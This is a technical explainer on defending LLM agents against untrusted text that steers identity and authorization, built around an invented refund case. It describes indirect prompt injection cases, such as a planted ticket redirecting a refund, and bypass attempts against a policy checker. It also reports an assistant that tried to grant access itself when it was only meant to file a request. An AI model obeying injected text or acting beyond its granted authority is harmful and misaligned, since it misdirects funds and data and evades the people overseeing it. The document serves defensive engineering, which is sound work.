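# Keeping untrusted data out of identity and authorization decisions in LLM agents

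## How untrusted text comes to decide what an agent may do

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions are tool calls, such as sending an email, editing a file, querying a database or paying out money. Each tool usually runs with the permissions of the person or company that deployed the agent. The model also reads a lot of text written by strangers, because people want agents to handle emails, web pages and support tickets. When a value from that text ends up in a tool call, the stranger who wrote it may be deciding whom the agent acts for, which records it touches, or where the money goes.

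### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that tool-calling agents run. The application keeps a conversation history, a list of messages that each have a role: system (the developer's instructions), user (the request), assistant (the model's output) or tool (a result). On each turn, the application flattens the list into one string and passes it to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either an answer in prose or a request to call a named tool with arguments. The application, rather than the model, decides whether to run the call and executes it. It then appends the result to the history and queries the model again, until the model answers in prose.

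So ordinary code has a natural place to check a call, after the model proposes it and before it runs. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, the sequence of calls emerges at run time from the model's reading of a context that includes retrieved documents and tool results. Anyone who can write to one of those sources has some influence over which call comes next and with what arguments.

Indirect prompt injection deliberately exploits that influence. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool result for an agent to read. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a manager a summary of recent project emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The history labels that email as a tool result, but the label is part of the same string as everything else the model receives, and nothing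 guarantees that the model will treat the email as data rather than instructions.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways untrusted data can lead to harm. In attribution confusion, the agent mistakes planted text for the user's instruction. In a data-flow violation, a value from one tool call is used as an argument in another where it doesn't belong, even though the second call fits the task. In judgment manipulation, planted text such as a glowing product review influences a decision without giving any instruction. Checking a call's arguments can catch planted instructions and misplaced values, but it does little against judgment manipulation, because an agent that buys the worse kettle after reading fake reviews still makes a call with valid arguments.

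### A refund request

An invented case shows how ordinary a bad call can look. Dana works for a shop that manages its orders through a hosted service. The service calls each customer company a tenant and keeps the tenants' records apart; Dana's company is T-17. Dana signs in and asks the agent to refund order 5521 to the account on file. The agent looks up the order in the service's database, which gives an amount of 84.00 and the account AC-310. It then reads the support tickets attached to the order. Anyone can open a ticket through a public form, and an attacker has planted one that names AC-999 as the account for the refund and T-40 as the tenant. The model proposes a call to `issue_refund(tenant_id, order_id, account, amount, note)` with these values:

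| Argument | Declared type | Proposed value | Where the value came from | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tenant_id` | "T-" and digits | T-40 | planted ticket | passes |
| `order_id` | whole number | 5521 | Dana's request | passes |
| `account` | "AC-" and three digits | AC-999 | planted ticket | passes |
| `amount` | positive number, two decimals | 84.00 | order record | passes |
| `note` | text, up to 500 characters | a line referring to the ticket | the model, drawing on the ticket | passes |

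The correct call would have T-17 and AC-310 in the same slots and would pass in the same way. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, illustrates this with a payout tool. A type schema can reject a malformed account number, but it cannot determine whether a well-formed one is authorized. Capability gating, Mellafe Zuvic's term for deciding in advance which tools the agent can call, doesn't help either, because Dana's job includes refunds and the agent therefore needs `issue_refund`. The missing step is per-call authorization, which decides whether this particular call, with these values, may run.

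### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it requested. The refund call passes authentication because Dana signed in, the agent holds the service's credential, and the payment system receives a valid key.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer version of the same failure. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent hands the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of this chain can verify its caller but cannot detect that text in an email led the caller to exceed what the user had allowed.

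A cryptographic signature shows who signed a record, but not whether its content carries any authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) considers a legitimate component that signs a record whose content an attacker controls. The signature is valid, so the signature check correctly admits the record. Where no further gate covered the action requested in the record, the call reached the tool 38% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 100% of the time with GPT-4.1-nano. Both models are small and now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the signature's limitation doesn't depend on the model.

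Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that the problem is timing. Conventional systems check entitlements once, at sign-in, and attach fixed privileges to the identity, but an agent's reliability changes with each thing it reads. They also argue, by reduction from the halting problem, that no verifier can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever exceed a fixed set of permissions. That limit applies to predicting behaviour in advance. Checking the refund call's five values when the agent makes the call requires no such prediction, which is a good reason to put the check there.

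### Hardy's compiler

The pattern is decades older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a permission called "home files license", which let it write any file in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

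Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the directory SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being changed, when the staff added the license.

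Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own license, and had no way to specify which one it was relying on when it asked to open a file. This confusion gives the confused deputy its name. The term describes a program with legitimate authority that is led into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorize writing to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a user with no right to write to BILL would have had no capability to give. Agents mostly work with names, such as AC-999, which anyone can type into a ticket.

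*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three ways in which agents differ from the compiler. An agent's decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt. Its authority passes through a chain of people, operators, sub-agents and services. Finally, the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, whereas at Tymshare it was explicit. This means the culprit need not be the caller. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler supplied the bad name, whereas Dana is honest and the bad name comes from someone else.

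*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy as a case where the agent has permission for a resource and the signed-in user does not. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures. Running the call with the employee's own rights prevents this. In the refund case, it would also block a refund in tenant T-40, where Dana has no rights. But Dana may issue refunds for T-17, and if the service lets its users choose the account, Dana's rights allow a payment to AC-999 as well as one to AC-310.

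### Taint tracking and Denning's labels

Taint tracking, a method from classical security, follows values instead of callers. A taint is a mark on a value showing that someone untrusted could have chosen or influenced it. Marks enter at sources, spread as the program computes with marked values, and are checked at sinks, the sensitive operations that untrusted data must not control. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to agents, defining a source as any tool whose return value may contain an attacker's content and a sink as any tool whose call may have a security-relevant effect. For Dana, the tool that reads tickets is a source and `issue_refund` is a sink.

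A standard account of how marks spread dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every stored object a security class and defined two things on the classes. The relation $A \to B$ means that information of class $A$ may flow into class $B$. The operator $\oplus$ gives the class of anything computed from inputs of two classes. A value computed from inputs of classes $A_1, \dots, A_n$ may go into an object of class $B$ only if

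$$A_1 \oplus \dots \oplus A_n \to B.$$

An object with a fixed class behaves like a sink, so a write to it fails if the relation does not hold. If an object has no fixed class, it takes on the class of the data written to it.

Denning showed that these pieces form a lattice if the flow rules are consistent. A lattice is a set of labels in which any two have a least upper bound, or join. If information may flow from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, it must also be allowed to flow from $a$ to $c$, because otherwise two permitted copies would produce a forbidden one. A sensible rule that permits `c := a + b` must also permit `c := a`, because the two are the same when $b$ is zero. Data therefore keeps its mark when it is copied or combined with other data.

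Denning used this algebra for secrecy, to keep classified data out of unclassified files, and Costa and colleagues use it for trust. The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The join of T and U is U, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A finer version labels each value with the set of people who could have written it, and joins two labels by taking the union of the sets. A value's provenance is the record of which sources contributed to it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, AC-999 is in the call because of the planted ticket, but the ticket doesn't justify paying AC-999.

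Under these rules a value's trust level can only fall, but useful work sometimes requires raising it. Raising it is called endorsement, an explicit and recorded decision to trust a value for a stated use. Costa and colleagues allow one form of endorsement through data types. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted text and can answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer in a consequential call because the attacker controls at most one bit. The model may still answer "does this ticket ask for a refund?" incorrectly, but an attacker cannot use the answer to supply an account number.

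Implicit flows, as Denning calls them, were awkward to handle from the beginning. In the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where $b$ starts at a nonzero value, anyone who later inspects $b$ learns whether $a$ was zero, although no line copies $a$ into $b$. Denning describes a remedy by Fenton that labels the program counter (the marker of which instruction runs next) and raises that label whenever the program enters a branch that depends on labelled data. This works because the branches are visible in the code.

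### Why a language model breaks propagation

A model also has branches, in a sense, but they are somewhere in its weights. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a poisoned search result describes a new compliance procedure, and the agent then calls an upload tool instead of the one its workflow would normally use. Their auditing tool, which works on logs after the event, tests for the link by replacing the search result with neutral text and checking whether the call would still have happened. They name two other ways to lose track of where data came from. Models paraphrase and summarize, so the output may contain no string that matches the source. An agent's memory can also store a value in one session and return it days later in another, without the label that marked its origin.

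All of these stem from the lack of a rule for combining labels across a model call. In addition, the sum takes the labels of both operands because both affect it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sightline* that a model has no comparable rule because there is no program text to analyse. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model draws on earlier text, gives every input at least a little weight, and they prove that a small weight does not guarantee that the input had no effect. *PACE* (2026) notes that taint tracking needs every transformation to carry a label, but agents keep sending data through opaque transformations. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) observes that, without further information, an analysis can only treat every model reply as tainted or every reply as clean.

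Both choices fail on Dana's refund. The basic labelled agent that Costa and colleagues define makes the cautious choice and gives the model's reply the join of the labels of everything in the history. With a trusted system message, a trusted request, a trusted order record and one untrusted ticket, that is

$$T \sqcup T \sqcup T \sqcup U = U.$$

All five arguments inherit U, including 5521, which Dana typed. A rule requiring trusted arguments for consequential calls therefore blocks the refund to AC-999. It would also block the correct refund to AC-310, just because the agent had read the ticket. If the analysis treats the reply as clean, both refunds go through.

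Xu and colleagues studied the inputs that programs paste into prompts, at call sites from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, and found that 12–14% of those inputs never reached the output. The cautious choice of tainting everything is therefore right for about seven inputs in eight. But the figure concerns whole outputs, and the ticket may well have reached Dana's output legitimately, through the note. Checking the refund requires knowing which input determined the account, which the figure doesn't measure. Unnecessary labels also accumulate, because each tainted reply goes back into the history and taints the next one.

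### Three entry points

Tainted data can take over the decision at three different places, and closing one leaves the others open.

Untrusted text can supply the caller's identity. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this kind of fault in OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through chat services. OpenClaw's list of permitted Telegram senders could match on a username, which can change hands, so anyone who picked up an abandoned name could pass as its former owner. The repaired version accepts only numeric sender IDs, which do not change. In the refund call, `tenant_id` plays the same role. If the service uses that field to determine whom it is serving, the writer of the ticket has made it treat Dana as belonging to another company.

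Untrusted text can supply an authority-bearing argument. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, define this as an argument whose value can change the call's principal (the party on whose authority the agent acts), recipient, resource or execution authority. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, hold that injection becomes dangerous only when untrusted content determines such an argument, and that its presence in the context does no harm by itself. If a user asks for a summary of a web page by email, the page has to influence the body of the message but must not determine the recipient. Likewise, the ticket may influence the `note` on Dana's refund but must not set the `account`.

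Untrusted text can also get into the policy, the rule that the check compares the call against. In some systems, a model writes the list of permitted calls from the user's request before any tool runs. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a stranger's text can come to count as part of that request. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software replaces earlier turns with a model-written summary, a step known as compaction, and some products insert the summary as a user message. In the paper's example, a customer asks a banking agent about spending in March, a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and the policy blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permits exactly that payment. Although the check worked correctly, the system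 now treats the attacker's account number as trusted without anyone having endorsed it, which is known in this field as laundering.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no element of the policy come from model output at any stage, including when someone drafts the policy offline. A shop would break that rule if it had a model compile its approved payout accounts from old tickets, and the resulting list might include AC-999.

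Designers of defences disagree about what a check on Dana's refund should test. Some would test the caller's identity, taking the tenant from Dana's signed-in session and never from the model. Others would test the account itself and refuse any that is missing from a list the operator controls. Those who favour provenance would test where the account came from and refuse AC-999 because a ticket supplied it. Those who favour intent would test the account against what Dana asked for and refuse any except the one on file, even one that came from a trusted source.

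## Taking identity from the session and never from the model

If the model cannot set a value, nobody can change that value by putting text in front of the model. This is the reason to take identity from the session. Suppose the refund service takes the tenant only from Dana's signed-in session. Whatever the planted ticket leads the model to write, the refund still runs in T-17, because no code copies the model's output into the tenant field. In Denning's terms, the session is the tenant field's only input, so the field's label stays trusted however many tickets the agent reads.

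The guarantee holds for any model and any injection, so this one argument has no attack success rate to measure. Taking identity from the session also needs no extra model call and doesn't block the correct refund.

A weaker version lets the model supply the tenant and then checks it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes how many services would do this. When user $p$ asks for the data of tenant $t$, the service looks up $\mathcal{E}(p)$, the set of tenants that $p$ may see, and returns the data if $t \in \mathcal{E}(p)$. When an agent supplies $t$, planted text can influence it. The check would still reject a request for T-40, because Dana has rights only in T-17. But an outside bookkeeper might work for thirty shops on the same service, and a ticket planted in one shop could then lead the agent to request data from any of the other twenty-nine and pass the check. A single injection can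 therefore reach every tenant the caller may see. Taking the tenant from the session limits that reach to one tenant, provided that the bookkeeper picks the active shop in the ordinary interface and not by telling the model.

### From sign-in to tool call

Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes an early example of this mistake in an assistant that searches a user's bank transactions. The prompt contains the user's ID, and the model copies it into the search call along with the dates and the search term. A user who mentions a different ID in the question may get the model to copy that one instead. Microsoft's fix is to remove the ID from the fields the model fills in and have ordinary code read it from the sign-in data.

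In the repaired sequence, Dana signs in, and the server stores a user ID and the tenant T-17 in the session. The application describes `issue_refund` to the model with four arguments, leaving out `tenant_id`. The model proposes a call with those four. The runtime, the software that executes tool calls, then adds T-17 from the session and runs the function.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, supports this through a parameter of type `ToolRuntime`. The framework omits that parameter from the schema it sends to the model and supplies it when the tool runs. In the current code, which LangChain's *Runtime* documents, the developer declares what the context contains and passes in the values at the start of each run. Dana's tool would look roughly like this:

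```python
@dataclass
class Context:
    tenant_id: str

@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: int, account: str, amount: float, note: str,
                 runtime: ToolRuntime[Context]) -> str:
    """Refund an order."""
    tenant_id = runtime.context.tenant_id   # from Dana's session
    ...
```

In LangChain, this context stays fixed for the run, while tools can update state as the conversation goes on. LangChain recommends putting user IDs in the context.

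Older LangChain code marks individual arguments instead, and LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* still documents the marker. A tool with a marked argument has two schemas. In the example in LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, the schema for the model omits `user_id`, but the tool's own input schema requires it, so the application has to add the ID to every call before running it. According to a forum reply to eddienubes in *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, LangChain's older AgentExecutor doesn't inject the value, so a developer needs either LangGraph, the runtime underneath LangChain's current agents, or a custom executor.

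Leaving a name out of the schema also doesn't stop a model from producing it. *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026) reports that a Claude model called a function it hadn't been offered, and that the call ran because no code checked the name against the list of permitted tools. A model could likewise supply an undeclared `tenant_id`, so the runtime has to overwrite it or refuse the call.

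Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* describes the same split in the Agent Development Kit (ADK), where the model sets a tool's arguments and the developer can set its Tool Context in code. According to Google's *Custom Tools for ADK*, ADK adds the context after the model has decided to make the call. For tools that a developer cannot modify, Google suggests a function that runs before each call and blocks it if the user ID in the arguments differs from the one stored for the session. This check restricts the model about as tightly as removing the argument would, because it accepts only a single value and not a set of entitlements. TanStack's *Runtime Context* documents a similar feature for passing a user ID or tenant to a tool without putting it in the prompt.

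ADK's version is vulnerable because Google's examples keep the user ID in session state, which is mutable. Tools reach that state through their Tool Context and can write to it. Google's *State* also describes an option, `output_key`, that saves the agent's final reply in state under a name the developer chooses. The same page gives `user_is_authenticated` as an example of something to store there. If a tool or `output_key` puts model-written text in the entry that holds the tenant, the ticket's author can again influence which tenant is used, even though `tenant_id` appears in no schema. The application should write identity once, at sign-in, to a place that no tool or model output can change.

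### Refusing identity-shaped arguments

Hidden arguments protect only the tools whose developers remember to use them. *Threaded actor is a contract parameter, not an argument*, a design record for a chatbot package in the PHP framework Laravel, sets out a stricter rule. The package's first version passed the signed-in user to every tool, and its documentation told developers to rely on that. A tool that instead read `user_id` from the model's arguments would leak other people's data without raising an error.

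The maintainers changed the package so that every tool receives the signed-in user as its first parameter. The package also refuses to register a tool if its schema contains a name such as `user_id`, `account_id`, `tenant_id` or `on_behalf_of`. There is no way to opt out. The maintainers considered a warning instead but rejected it because people ignore warnings. Under this rule, Dana's original tool would fail to register on a developer's machine, before any customer could use it.

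The list matches spellings, so it misses some parameters that identify a user and rejects some that don't. The maintainers concede that `target`, `for_user` and `requested_by` would pass the check, and they treat the new first parameter as the main defence. Their guide, *Threaded actor*, even advises renaming `customer_id` to `customer_reference` where a tool needs to look up other customers. Such a tool may be legitimate, but the model still picks whose data it returns, and the list no longer applies. The list includes `account_id` because it often means a user's login account, but in a refund tool it would mean the account that receives the money. A developer who hit the error would probably rename it `account`, which is what Dana's tool already calls it.

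Laravel AI Guardrails' *Control A — Tool Firewall* overwrites such arguments instead of refusing the tool. Let $A$ be the model's arguments, $S$ the set of names the tool declares, $O$ the names that denote an owner and $p$ the signed-in user. The tool receives

$$A' = (A \setminus O) \cup \{k \mapsto p \mid k \in O \cap S\}.$$

The firewall discards whatever the model wrote in the owner fields and fills every owner field the tool declares with the signed-in user. If user 42 is signed in and the model proposes a refund on behalf of user 999, the refund runs for user 42. By default, the firewall also overwrites owner fields inside nested arguments. If nobody is signed in, it blocks any call that has an owner field.

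Under this formula, the firewall would leave T-40 unchanged in Dana's case, because the default owner names are `user_id`, `owner_id`, `account_id` and `customer_id`, not `tenant_id`. Adding `tenant_id` to the list wouldn't be enough, because the firewall would fill it with Dana's user ID instead of T-17. If the refund's destination were called `account_id`, the firewall would write Dana's user ID where the payment account belongs. Refusing to register the tool exposes such a clash before release, so it is the better rule for tools a team writes itself. Overwriting is more useful for existing tools whose schemas the team cannot change.

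Both rules cover what the model writes. The request that opens the conversation needs the same care, since a browser can put an identity field in it directly. For this reason, *Reject caller-supplied execution identity fields at /api/deepchat boundary* proposes that the chat endpoint of Drupal's AI module refuse fields such as `executor_uid`.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Once the tool has the right tenant, it usually has to call another service that holds the records. That service receives only the request and its credential. Google describes two choices for the credential: the agent's own identity, often a service account that it uses for every user, or the user's identity.

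A shared service account removes much of this protection. If the agent's credential is valid for every tenant, the refund service has no basis for rejecting T-40. The hidden `tenant_id` then protects Dana only if every tool fills it in correctly, because the service cannot detect a wrong value. Microsoft rates combining a model-written user ID with a service identity as high risk, since an attacker could go through every user's records. With a token issued on the user's behalf, the service can limit the same attack to data that user is already allowed to see. Google accepts using the agent's own identity where all users have the same access, but notes that every action will then appear to come from the agent unless the tools log the user separately.

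OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application call another with limited permissions, has an extension called token exchange, which lets an agent trade the user's token for a new one that records both the user and the agent. A service can then give the agent fewer rights than the user. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had attacked it. In the design Vuppala proposes, the application identifies the caller as the assistant and rejects the change, even though the user's sign-in is valid. A shared administrator account would have let the change through, and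 the log would not have shown who wanted it.

These tokens carry OAuth permissions in fixed bundles called scopes, and Google warns that a scope often covers more than the agent needs. Dana's token, for example, might permit refunds on every order in T-17. Vuppala recommends a further extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which can limit a token to one action on one resource.

The link between a tool call and the user who authorized it can also be lost after sign-in. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server can use every tool on it, and that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes how some servers also store one authorization and reuse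 it for other callers.

### What the frameworks provide by default

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assessed how much of this developers get without building it themselves. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and derived eight requirements for keeping an agent within the authority it was given under that condition. They examined three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorization specification. They rated MCP twice, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside other identity standards.

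| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP, rated beside frameworks | MCP, rated beside standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | absent | partial | partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | absent | absent | absent |
| Credential works only for its holder | absent | partial | partial |
| Short-lived credentials | absent | yes | yes |
| Automatic key rotation | absent | partial | absent |
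| Prompt revocation | absent | partial | absent |
| Tamper-evident audit trail | absent | absent | partial |
| Decisions made outside the model | absent | partial | partial |

LangGraph's record is blank even though the runtime context described above gives developers a safe place to put T-17. This is because LangGraph doesn't require developers to use the context and doesn't check calls against it. The ratings describe what happens when a developer adds nothing, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

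The evidence is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and they read the specification for MCP, where their two sets of ratings disagree on three of the eight rows. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills these gaps. But Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit of LangChain and LangGraph also found no per-call authorization by default, so that finding seems solid for those two.

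As a remedy, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that sits between agents and tools. Each time one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that permits no more than the old one and works only for the receiving agent. They simulated 2,000 of these handovers, without a language model, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with a general credential could reach all 8,100, because that credential works everywhere by design. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average, a number that depends on the size of the task rather than the environment. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, too little to justify leaving the check out.

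Each grant from the broker pairs a tool with a resource. A grant to refund order 5521 would stop a hijacked agent from refunding other orders, but it wouldn't restrict where the money goes unless someone adds a condition on the account.

### The refund with the tenant fixed

Dana's refund now runs in T-17 whatever the ticket contains, and the token identifies both Dana and the agent. But the call still pays AC-999, the account the model chose. Dana's session can't supply a replacement, because it records who Dana is, not where a customer's money should go. Laravel AI Guardrails cautions that "Re-scoping is not authorization," and Microsoft states that its pattern stops only attacks that swap one user for another.

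So the service that holds the records has to check ownership as well. The guide to the Laravel chatbot package shows the usual way to handle an order number chosen by the model, which is to search only the signed-in user's orders. A query for someone else's order then returns nothing. Dana's service would look for order 5521 among T-17's orders and then check that the account belongs to the customer who placed the order. The refund fails because AC-999 doesn't belong to that customer. If the service checked only the order, it would pay the attacker, since order 5521 is T-17's.

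Even a full ownership check can let through a refund that Dana is allowed to make but never asked for. If the ticket led the model to propose another T-17 order, together with the account on file for that order, every record would match.

The shop could take the first position further and remove `account` and `amount` from the schema too. The tool would read both from the order record, and the model would supply only the order number and the note. If refunds always go back to the account on file, this is probably the best design available, because nothing in the ticket can supply an account. It fails when the task needs a value that no trusted record contains yet. A customer may have closed the old account, or Dana may want to email a supplier for the first time. The model then has to supply the account or the address, and checking Dana's identity does not show whether it is the right one.

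## Checking each value against lists the operator controls

When the model has to supply the account, the second position is to check it against a list. The operator (the company that runs the agent) lists the accounts that may receive refunds, and ordinary code refuses all others. AC-999 isn't on the list, so a refund to it fails whether the account came from a ticket, the order record or a mistake by the model.

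Checking the finished call is appealing largely because it works without tracking where each value came from. Tracking would require a rule for combining the labels of a language model's inputs into a label for its output, and no reliable rule exists. The check also covers causes other than planted text. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a model with a backdoor in its weights and a model misled by an email both end up proposing a call, and that the check handles both calls the same way.

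The limit on the agent also does not depend on how easily the model is fooled. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran two small open models through 13 tasks with planted instructions. A warning in the prompt cut the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's call from 86% to 55%, but it barely helped Qwen2.5-1.5B (67% to 65%). With a check that permitted only the calls each task needed, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 84% and 64% of runs, but every attack that got through came from one task. The choice of model affected only how often the attacks that the policy allowed got through.

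### Why a valid call may still be unauthorized

Both versions of Dana's refund fit the tool's schema. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of calls in AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for agents under attack. A user asks a banking agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice. The correct call sets the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1200. An attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent change payment 6, with the attacker's account as the recipient. Both calls are well formed and use the same tool.

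The list of approved accounts belongs in a policy that the runtime checks separately from the schema, because authorization depends on the user and the session, while the same schema usually serves every user. A developer could instead write the accounts into the schema as the only permitted values, and the schema would act as an allowlist if the runtime enforced them. But frameworks send the schema to the model, so every approved account would appear in the prompt.

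Capability gating is still useful. Sharma and colleagues measured two reference policies on AgentDojo. The first allowed only the tools each task needed and left 99 of 609 attacks open. It stopped the rest because they needed a tool that the task didn't use. In the 99, as in Dana's refund, the attack and the legitimate task need the same tool. The second policy also listed the exact arguments and left one attack open. It shows what per-call authorization could achieve at best, because it was derived from the benchmark's own solutions, which no operator has in advance. Even so, it allowed on average only 91% of the calls a task required.

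### ScopeGate's checks in order

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's implementation of this position, runs between the model and the tools, and no model takes part in its decision. In simplified form:

```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        if call.name not in policy.tools:
            return DENY("scope")
        rule = policy.tools[call.name]

        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_args.items():
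            if call.args[name] not in allowed:
                return DENY("authorization")

        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return DENY("money")

        if rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_idempotency:
            if context.idempotency_key is None:
                return DENY("idempotency")

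        return ALLOW
    except Exception:
        return DENY("error")
```

Suppose the shop's policy lists `issue_refund`, approves the accounts on file for T-17's customers, and sets a ceiling of 200. The proposed refund passes the scope check because the policy lists the tool. It fails the authorization check because AC-999 isn't an approved account, and the later checks never run.

The correct refund to AC-310 continues to the money check, where 84.00 is within the ceiling. The last check is for an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key must come from trusted context. ScopeGate rejects the call if the key is missing, which limits the damage from an agent stuck in a loop. A call runs only after passing every check that its rule requires.

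ScopeGate also fails closed, meaning it refuses the call if the check crashes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes similar checks that do the opposite. They test the tool name, arguments and database state, but an error in a check lets the original call run, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate work. That choice is risky against an attacker. In Python, for example, testing whether a list belongs to a set raises an error, so a model that supplied the account as a list instead of a string could crash the authorization check, and the call would then go to the tool.

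### Keeping the model out of the policy

Looking up the account is useful only if the attacker cannot change the list. The planted ticket can lead the model to propose AC-999 instead of AC-310, but it cannot add AC-999 to a list that the operator wrote and the runtime loaded from somewhere the model cannot reach. If a model writes or extends the list, the same ticket can corrupt both the call and the list, so the check compares one attacker-chosen value with another. Mellafe Zuvic calls this design circular.

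The rule also applies when model output reaches the list indirectly. Suppose the shop exports its approved accounts from its customer records every night, and its support agent has a tool for updating those records. An attacker opens a ticket asking to change an account to AC-999, the agent makes the change, and the next export adds AC-999 to the approved list. To follow the rule, the shop would have to leave agent-written fields out of the export, or require customers to sign in and change their accounts themselves.

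Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that nothing the agent does along the way can loosen it. This rules out policies that a model writes from the user's request, though some people defend that approach.

### What the frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of three public codebases to see whether anything checks a call's argument values against a policy before the tool runs. All three restrict which tools the agent can call, but none authorizes argument values by default.

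LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the shape of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't block it. LlamaIndex, another agent framework, checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services, restricts actions through a list of allowed actions and the API key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplies. Stripe recommends a restricted key, whose permissions determine which tools are available. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may apply further checks.

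Developers can add the missing step themselves. In LangChain, they can add deterministic checks around tool calls with middleware, which is code that runs before or after each step. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes optional middleware that pauses selected calls for a person's approval, and newer versions can decide whether to pause based on the arguments. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* cautions that tool guardrails in its Agents SDK run only on the tools a developer attaches them to. For authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends comparing the target, the arguments and the calling identity with a written scope before each sensitive call, and failing closed if the review becomes unavailable. This approach is close to ScopeGate.

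### How ScopeGate performed

To show that the gap is real, Mellafe Zuvic ran a fixed malicious call through LangChain's ordinary dispatch code, connected to a simulated payment service. The call changed the payout account to the attacker's. With ScopeGate in front of the tool, the authorization check refused the same call.

Another 48 hand-written bypass attempts then changed letter case, inserted invisible characters, substituted look-alike letters, misspelled tool names, used values of the wrong type and left out the idempotency key. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An exact lookup easily stops most of them, because any change to an account number produces a string that isn't on the list.

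The suite exposed one bug, which was in the money check. An earlier prototype refused any amount greater than the ceiling. NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results, is never greater than anything, so it passed. The repaired check accepts only finite numbers between zero and the ceiling.

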